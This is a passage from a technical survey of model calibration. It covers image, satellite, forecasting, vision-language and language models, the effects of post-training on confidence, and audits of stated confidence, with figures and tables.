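Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because they specialise in local patterns such as edges and textures, but they didn't test this explanation. The convolutional networks' higher accuracy could also explain part of their better calibration, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has less room for overconfidence. Noise is another concern on the smallest dataset, where a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.03 even if all 780 ultrasound images were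 available for testing. The results agree across four datasets, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, but a comparison of only two networks of each type is still weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

Fine-tuning also removed the unusual behaviour under shift. When Hekler and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption to the skin images, ECE rose with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE of the four.

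Pretraining on medical images may improve calibration more than the choice of architecture does. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2025) compared models pretrained on retinal images, tissue slides or chest X-rays with models pretrained on general images. Models pretrained on high-quality images from the relevant field using self-supervision, which needs no labels, were better calibrated than those with general pretraining. Standard recalibration did not fully remove the differences between models trained on different data.

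### What could cause the underconfidence

Broad architecture type is unlikely to be the cause, because the newer group includes both a convolutional network and transformers. BEiT-B/16 and ViT-B/16 are also similar in design, yet only BEiT was underconfident. The amount of pretraining data can't be the whole explanation, since ViT was pretrained on the same large dataset as the newer models. Masked image modelling isn't necessary for underconfidence, because ConvNeXt was underconfident without it.

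The training recipe is a more promising explanation. Recent recipes often include label smoothing, mixup or CutMix, which soften the labels and so lower confidence. For example, label smoothing with α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes sets the target for the true class at 0.90. A network that reaches this target on easy photographs and classifies 99% of them correctly is underconfident by 0.09 on them. This is close to ConvNeXt's ECE, but the match could be a coincidence. Hekler and colleagues mention regularization and augmentation as possible causes but don't list the settings used to train each checkpoint.

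Hekler and colleagues describe their checkpoints only by architecture, size and pretraining data, so it is also hard to tell which training recipes they tested. Hugging Face, which distributes timm's weights, has two versions of ViT-B/16 that fit the description. One follows the original recipe, and the other, labelled "augreg", adds augmentation and regularization. If they used the augreg version, ViT's recipe was closer to those of the newer models, and regularization would be a less convincing explanation for the difference. Their EVA checkpoint is probably the small version of EVA-02, which a copy of timm's documentation on OpenI lists with 22 million parameters, about a quarter as many as ViT-B/16, and an image width of 336 pixels instead of the usual 224. If so, EVA also differs from the others in size and resolution.

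Earlier measurements of ConvNeXt also suggest that calibration depends on the details of the checkpoint. Pinto and colleagues and *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* each reported an ECE below 3% for a Base-size ConvNeXt with the same pretraining dataset, whereas Hekler and colleagues measured 9.4%. Differences in binning are unlikely to explain the gap, since the errors are large compared with sampling noise. The studies may have used different weights or prepared the images differently. In either case, ConvNeXt's architecture and pretraining dataset are not enough to determine its ECE.

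Hekler and colleagues attribute the newer models' robustness on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar images, because the robustness disappeared on skin images. But the move to skin images also replaced the last stage of training with one that used different labels and settings. If softened labels in the original stage caused the underconfidence, replacing that stage could also have removed it. Comparing the six models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in several ways. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same pretrained ConvNeXt on ImageNet several times, with and without each kind of softened label.

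### Sixteen frozen encoders for satellite images

Satellite images provide a useful comparison, because an audit from 2026 used the same simple last stage for every model. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts*, tested 16 image encoders. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs. They then tested the classifiers on four datasets under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five severities. The averages for the two pretrained groups are:

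| Test images | ECE, satellite pretraining | ECE, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Almost every model became more overconfident as the corruption grew. The corruptions were severe. Under cloud corruption, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34% at severity 3 and to 15% at severity 5. Few models could have been underconfident enough at the start to offset such a large drop.

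The exception was Swin-Tiny, a small version of Swin. Its ECE was the highest of the 16 models on clean images, at 0.064, but the lowest at cloud severity 3, at only 0.09. Prithvi, a satellite model, had nearly the same clean ECE, 0.062, but reached 0.59 at that severity. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, then raised Swin-Tiny's ECE by 0.069 and lowered Prithvi's by 0.066. The most likely reason is that Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images while Prithvi was overconfident, a difference ECE doesn't show. This may also help explain why the models' ECE ranking on clean images barely correlated with their ranking under cloud, with a Kendall correlation of 0.07 at severity 3.

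Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents a range of possible functions instead of a single one. This again lowered confidence, which roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but raised it from 0.036 to 0.108 on clean images. Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped only partly.

Pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage on clean images and was associated with worse calibration under shift, in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. This contrasts with Huang and Razavian's result for medical images, though they compared different models and didn't study the same corruptions. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' outputs changed less when the images were corrupted, so the classifier's confidence may have fallen less. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis, partly because Panopticon, one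 of the satellite encoders, also changed little but was the least prone to confident errors. The two groups of encoders differ in architecture, size and augmentation as well as in their pretraining images.

### Forecasting models

Time series models predict quantities such as hourly sales or blood glucose, so they have no top answer whose confidence an auditor could check. Instead, many of them predict quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is a value that the outcome should fall below 90% of the time. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, measured calibration at the nine levels q = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9:

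error = (1/9) Σ_q |q − share of outcomes below the predicted q-quantile|

They also checked how often outcomes fell inside the predicted intervals. An overconfident model's intervals are too narrow and contain too few outcomes.

The audit covered five large pretrained models, which forecast six datasets without fine-tuning. Two baselines, the statistical method ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, learned from each dataset separately. The pretrained models' errors were mostly near or below 0.05, and they were neither overconfident nor underconfident in general. The baselines had larger errors and were consistently underconfident. All the models were overconfident on a dataset of monthly patent counts.

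Adler and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models avoid overconfidence because their loss rewards correct quantiles, while image and text models minimise classification or reconstruction error. This explanation is incomplete, since cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also rewards the true probabilities. Another difference is that the pretrained forecasting models did not finish training with repeated passes over a small dataset, the stage at which overconfidence should arise according to Carrell and colleagues' account. But that account doesn't explain why N-BEATS, which learned from each dataset separately, was underconfident.

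To make long forecasts, some models predict a limited number of steps, add those predictions to the input, and repeat. The three models that Adler and colleagues tested this way, however, were all overconfident. One method continues separately from each predicted quantile. When it predicted 16 or 32 steps at a time, the share of outcomes inside its intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low. Continuing from many random samples of the predicted distribution worked better, as did predicting more steps at once.

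A larger audit, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and found more miscalibration. Sundial, which forecasts by random sampling, was strongly overconfident, with only 40% of outcomes falling inside its 80% intervals. The results also weaken the explanation based on the loss, because Moirai models trained with NLL had average errors of 0.048 to 0.054, about the same as the best models trained to predict quantiles.

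Pooling all forecast steps hid part of the miscalibration. If 95% of outcomes fall below the predicted 0.9 quantile one day ahead but only 85% do a week ahead, pooling the two gives exactly 90% and an error of zero, although each forecast is wrong by 5 percentage points. Across the 14 models, the error was 40% higher on average when computed separately for each step. Errors also cancelled between high and low forecasts. When one Moirai model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile.

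A single correction for all steps can't fix such errors, because it moves every forecast in the same direction. Isotonic recalibration, fitted on the earliest 20% of forecasts, lowered the pooled error by 37% but the step-by-step error by only 19%. The neutral average that Adler and colleagues found could therefore result from overconfidence in some forecasts offsetting underconfidence in others.

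### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, include CLIP and chat models that answer questions about pictures. Studies of the chat models have mostly used a handful of models to test ways of improving stated confidence, which a model writes as part of its answer. For example, *VL-Calibration* (2026) introduced a training method and tested it on three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, using visual reasoning benchmarks.

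*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) then examined whether such training connects a model's stated confidence to how it reaches its answer. It compared several methods at two model sizes and scored how well stated confidence reflected three steps: reading the image, reasoning about it and giving the answer. VL-Calibration lowered ECE but did not improve these scores overall. For every method and size, the connection was weakest for reading the image. A model's stated confidence can therefore match its average accuracy while hardly depending on whether it read the image correctly.

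## Language models before and after post-training, from 2020

A chat model can state its confidence in words, but auditors can also check the probabilities that every language model produces. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into a chat model, usually through instruction tuning, which teaches it to imitate good answers, and then reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more probable. Base models have mostly been well calibrated, but post-training has often made them overconfident.

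### Confidence in lettered options

A language model's confidence is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions. The auditor lists the options as A to D, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose the four letters get 0.54, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.90 gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, so the model chooses A with confidence 0.60. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) also counts variants such as "a" and "A." towards the same letter.

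Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the prompt has to show the answer options. Otherwise, several wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", would split its probability. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, because even their largest model chose it too rarely.

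### Free-form answers grouped by meaning

Most questions people ask a chat model aren't multiple choice. Asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence in Paris. Ordinary ECE doesn't apply either, because free-form answers have no fixed list of classes (*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, 2026).

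Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question 50 times and grouping the responses by meaning. If 35 responses name Paris, 10 Rome and 5 Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.70. For math problems, they could usually compare the final answers directly. For trivia, a second language model extracted a short answer from each full-sentence response and judged which answers meant the same thing, so its mistakes can affect the measured confidence. Sampling only 50 responses also adds error, and a share of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06.

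### From fine-tuned classifiers to GPT-4

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned two early pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers. They compared them with two much smaller networks, Decomposable Attention (DA) and ESIM, that had no such pretraining. In the table, each cell gives ECE on in-distribution data and then on shifted data:

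| Task | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 1.0% / 8.8% | 1.3% / 12.8% | 2.5% / 7.0% | 1.9% / 3.6% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 3.4% / 9.8% | 3.7% / 8.4% | 2.7% / 8.5% | 2.3% / 9.6% |
| Which continuation is most plausible? | 6.0% / 40.4% | 7.0% / 19.6% | 2.5% / 12.6% | 1.8% / 11.9% |

BERT and RoBERTa have at least 27 times as many parameters as the older networks, but they were better calibrated in-distribution on two of the three tasks, and usually under shift as well. As in image models, label smoothing improved calibration under shift but worsened it in-distribution. On the third task, it lowered RoBERTa's ECE on shifted data from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it in-distribution from 1.8% to 8.8%.

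*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5, a model that generates its answers as text, was poorly calibrated on question answering. Phrasing each candidate answer in several ways improved calibration, as did retrieving relevant evidence.

Kadavath and colleagues then tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. When the answer options were lettered, calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to invite common misconceptions. Larger models were also more accurate, but Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large benchmark.

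They also asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false and recorded the probability of "true", called P(True). When models judged their own answers, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5 without solved examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples.

In a brief further experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. To illustrate the size of the correction, multiplying the logits for the earlier probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 by 2.5 would raise the top probability to 0.92, and a temperature of 2.5 would bring it back to 0.60.

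OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training harmed the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Calibration still differed widely among chat models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that, on questions from US medical licensing exams, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while those to which its predecessor GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

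Developers have rarely published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most evidence on post-training therefore comes from open-weight models whose developers release both the base and the tuned version.

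### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's confidence in the meaning of a whole answer should often be well calibrated, even though the model is trained to predict the next token. They reason that miscalibration would leave an easy way to lower the training loss.

Suppose a base model has a confidence of 0.7 on many questions, but its top answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.857, and of every other response by 1.333, would lower the confidence to 0.6. The average NLL of the correct responses would then fall by

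0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues had proved this for two-class predictors, and the new result extends it to free-form answers.

But a language model can make the adjustment only one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less probable, it has to change the probability of the first token, which requires estimating how likely each opening is to lead to Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the network can easily compute such estimates, it needs only a small addition to make the whole adjustment. They assume that pretraining finds all improvements that are this easy to learn, an assumption that existing theory supports only in part.

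The argument implies that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among meanings, even if it can't identify the right answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used smooth ECE to measure calibration error on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered with a word, a phrase or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which they used as a proxy for scale because developers often don't publish training details.

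Kadavath and colleagues instead found improvement with size, but they tested lettered options. Perhaps the results differ because small models have trouble with the lettered format itself.

### What breaks the prediction

The argument relies on a model being able to predict its final answer before it starts writing. With chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, it usually can't do this on a hard mathematical problem. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often had only a small lead. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest make scattered mistakes, confidence is 0.6 even though the most common answer is correct.

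To test the condition directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to output the final answer immediately, giving each answer as often as the model itself did. Where the add-on did this poorly, calibration error tended to be high. Most of these cases involved chain-of-thought reasoning. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and response style, all on GSM8K.

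The prediction can also fail if post-training optimises something other than NLL. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about test error and often keep training while the test loss rises. Guo and colleagues saw models become overconfident during this phase.

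### Entropy calibration and its scaling law

A model that is calibrated on short answers can still become too uncertain as it writes a long text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this by comparing a model's entropy while it generates text with its loss on text that people wrote:

error = |entropy per token while generating − NLL per token on human text|

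A language model's entropy is its expected loss if its probabilities are correct, so entropy and loss are equal for a perfect model. If entropy is above the loss, for example 3.0 compared with 2.5, the model is underconfident and its writing tends to become incoherent. If entropy is below the loss, the model is overconfident and its writing tends to be repetitive.

In the base models that Cao and colleagues tested, the entropy of generated text was too high and rose as the text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Models are trained only to continue text that people wrote, but when they generate, they continue their own text, including any mistakes. An odd token then makes the following ones harder to predict.

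To predict how this changes with scale, Cao and colleagues analyse a simplified model that learns from m tokens. The frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, so a smaller α means that rare tokens make up more of the text. The simplified model writes normally until it produces a token that it saw only once in training, after which its entropy jumps. With an unlimited vocabulary, the probability of producing such a token at any step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). This gives the scaling law

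log error = (1/α − 1) log m + C

For real models, Cao and colleagues take m to be the number of parameters, assuming that training data grows in proportion to model size. If α is 1.1, the slope is −0.091, and ten times as many parameters reduce the error by about 19% (10^(−0.091) = 0.81). If α is 1.5, the slope is −0.333 and the reduction is about 54%. Reducing the error by a factor of ten would take 100 billion times as many parameters if α is 1.1 and 1,000 times as many if α is 1.5.

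Cao and colleagues measured the error for 19 base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The slopes are approximate:

| Text | α | Predicted slope | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | +0.089 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | −0.2 | −0.35 |

As predicted, the error falls faster with size on code than on ordinary text. At the newer families' slopes, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the error by about 26% on articles and stories and 55% on code. The evidence for the exact law is weaker, because there are only three datasets and Llama 2 comes in only three sizes. The formula also doesn't strictly apply to the Wikipedia articles, because it assumes that α is greater than 1. Otherwise, the frequencies of an unlimited vocabulary would add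 up to infinity. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improve faster because of changes in their pretraining data.

Instruction tuning lowers entropy, which helps explain how chat models can write long, coherent texts even though their base models drift. But it also raises the loss on human text, and in the largest models entropy ended up below the loss. Generating at a temperature below 1 has similar effects. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle reach the right entropy without a higher loss, by lowering the probability of tokens likely to lead to high entropy later. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

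### Instruction tuning and the chat template

Chat models normally receive questions in a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Earlier comparisons gave tuned models the template and base models a plain prompt, so they couldn't separate the effect of the training from that of the format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, therefore also tested tuned models with the plain prompt. They used six open-weight models and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects:

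| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned, plain prompt | Accuracy: tuned, template | ECE: base | ECE: tuned, plain prompt | ECE: tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
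| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE. Tuning therefore caused most of the overall increase in ECE, but in the two Llama models the template raised ECE about as much as tuning did. With the template, the small Gemma model's ECE was about equal to its error rate of 42%, which means its confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer.

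Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options. At the small Gemma model's accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options could not exceed about 0.36, but the table reports 0.42. The table's scores therefore probably cover only the top answer.

The test set also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five per subject. With 285 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with 75% accuracy would have an expected ECE of up to about 0.06. The base models' calibration errors could be mostly noise, and so could the increase from 0.057 to 0.080 in the larger Llama model. The increases in the Qwen and Gemma models are too large to be mostly noise.

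*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also found worse calibration after post-training. It tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Redux, a rechecked version of MMLU. The post-trained model was more accurate than the base model (82.5% versus 77.2%), but its ECE was higher (0.127 versus 0.031). Its Brier score was also worse, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

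Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that a chat model gives higher confidence to an answer when the template presents it as the model's own. They put the same answer in the model's turn or the user's and asked the model whether it was correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers placed in its turn.

P(True) was 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn. The difference ranged from 0.07 for the larger Qwen model to 0.31 for the small Gemma model. ECE was also 0.10 higher on average. The difference in confidence was even larger when the models stated their confidence in words or as a percentage. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, P(True) was 0.08 higher.

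Only one of the four options can be correct, so a consistent model's confidences in them would add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found average totals of 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn, depending on how they measured confidence. They recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence, which reduces overconfidence without retraining but doesn't remove it.

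The effect also appeared on mathematical problems and free-form questions, though not equally in every model. For the larger Qwen model, moving the answer did not significantly change the ECE of P(True) on any of the three additional test sets.

### Why rewarding correct guesses favours overconfidence

Suppose that on a certain type of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. It answers A with probability q. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, its expected reward is

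0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

If a model gives probability q to an answer that is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is highest at q = 1, so reinforcement learning pushes it towards complete certainty. The expected NLL, −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), is lowest at the calibrated value, q = 0.6. Kadavath and colleagues gave a similar reason for the overconfidence of their tuned models, noting that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on the behaviour that earns the most reward.

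The same scoring discourages a model from admitting uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, more than abstaining. If wrong answers lost one point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and guessing would score better than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks score confident errors lower than abstentions.

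Human feedback can add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, tend to score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct.

### When tuning did little or no harm

If reward is the main cause, instruction tuning alone should harm calibration less, because it usually minimises NLL. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base model and a version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. This result supports the explanation, but it comes from only one model. Instruction tuning could still cause overconfidence through repeated passes over a small set of examples.

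The effect of tuning on calibration also depends on the answer format. Moore and colleagues compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, using many uncertainty measures based on token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, tuning significantly worsened calibration on many of the measures. When the models wrote their own answers to the same questions, calibration improved on some measures. However, many of these measures are based on entropy and were not designed to estimate the probability of a correct answer, so a lower ECE may not mean that the model's probabilities became more accurate.

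For models that take both images and text, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured P(True), the chat template lowered ECE in three of the six tuned models. In the larger Qwen model, ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.194.

Recalibration can often remove much of the overconfidence that post-training causes. After *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) recalibrated several chat models, their average ECE was below 5% on most benchmarks, and GPT-4o's never exceeded 4.8%. But on MMLU, GPT-4o had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 45.7%. Recalibration can lower the confidence of all these answers to their average accuracy, but it can't show which of them are wrong.

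## Audits of stated confidence in chat models, from 2025

Companies that sell access to chat models usually keep the weights secret and often withhold token probabilities. Anyone can still prompt a model to state its confidence, so audits of closed models often rely on those statements. Auditors can also use the same test on open and closed models, which is why *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used stated confidence to compare 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

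Token probabilities are also less useful when a model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the letter C gets a probability close to 1, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they had planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities. For the three models they could compare, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better.

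### Asking for a number

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each model for an answer from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. When a model refused or its reply didn't fit the format, they gave it a random answer with a confidence of 25%. Leaving out such replies would have favoured models that refuse mostly hard questions.

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models for a probability for every answer option and rescaled the numbers to add up to 1. They left out replies they couldn't read, then dropped every question that any model had failed to answer properly. This cut one set of 230 law school admission questions to 86, and those 86 may be easier than the full set. They also left out 54 replies such as "maybe", although these express uncertainty too.

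Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, as people do. On one test, 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. When many answers have a confidence of exactly 0.9, ECE can depend on whether 0.9 belongs to the bin below or the bin above.

A model's answers can also contain hedges such as "probably" or "might". Converting these to a confidence score requires a judge, usually a second language model.

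### Eighty models on one benchmark

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. (Tao had also led the 2023 study of 117,702 small image networks.) All the models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that includes both reasoning subjects, such as physics, and knowledge subjects, such as law. One prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a confidence. The researchers then measured confidence in three ways:

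| Measure | Source | Conversion to a number |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Every token in the response | Geometric mean of the probabilities |
| Numerical | A number that the model states | None needed |
| Linguistic | Hedging words in the response | Score from a judge, Llama 4 Maverick |

For a response of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the first measure is

confidence = exp((1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

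Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.77, their geometric mean. This reflects how predictable the wording was, so a wrong answer in standard phrases can score highly. Earlier studies instead used the probability of the answer letter A, B, C or D.

The linguistic measure did best, with an average ECE and AUROC roughly 10% better than the next best measure. However, Tao and colleagues checked the judge's reliability only in a small experiment, and the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, was also one of the 80 models, so it rated its own answers. Besides hedging, its ratings reflected format. It tended to rate responses as uncertain when they ignored the requested format, as those from small models often did. Many of these responses were wrong, which gave small models a high AUROC without any real ability to assess themselves.

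The comparisons between kinds of model rest mainly on one family, Qwen3, because its developer released many closely related versions:

| What varied | Effect on ECE | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Size, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | Lower in larger models | Higher in larger models, except with the linguistic measure |
| Post-training | Lower | Higher |
| Reasoning mode | Lower | Higher |
| Quantization | Slightly higher on two of the three measures | Slightly lower on the same two |

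The benefit of size levelled off, and the model with 8 billion parameters was competitive with larger ones. The two smallest models' confidence was often nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, usually changed the results by less than 5%. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, did better on the linguistic measure than an ordinary model of similar total size, but this comparison covered only one pair of models.

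The result for post-training and the evidence that it harms calibration on multiple-choice questions can both be true, because the studies measured different things. A base model has had little practice at answering a request for its confidence, so post-training can improve the confidence it states while making its probabilities for the options too extreme. The geometric mean of token probabilities over a whole response is a third measure, which depends on how uniformly the model phrases its reasoning.

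Accuracy predicted calibration poorly. The largest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode answered about 67% of the questions correctly, roughly 15 percentage points below GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but was among the best on all three confidence measures. ECE and AUROC were almost unrelated across models, especially for linguistic confidence. AUROC was over 10% higher for maths, physics, biology and health than for law, history, philosophy and psychology, so an average over MMLU-Pro depends on the benchmark's mix of subjects.

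### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits the temptation to pick the best-looking result. They tested 11 models, five with reasoning and six without, on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct.

The models erred in both directions, which the average does not show. They were overconfident on the law school questions, where accuracy was only 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions they were underconfident, except for the smallest, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

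Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only difficulty changes. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the actual probability. With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5%, below the actual probability of 92.0%.

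Stated confidence rose by 46 percentage points, while the actual probability of a correct answer rose by 82. Confidence that changes less than accuracy does will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the same pattern in people as well, because it requires only a noisy sense of how hard a question is, not a wish to appear competent.

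LifeEval has an advantage over most calibration tests. Because the life tables give a probability for every guess, the scores don't contain the chance variation of single right or wrong answers, which inflates ECE elsewhere. The two groups of models differed greatly:

| Models | Actual probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
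| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

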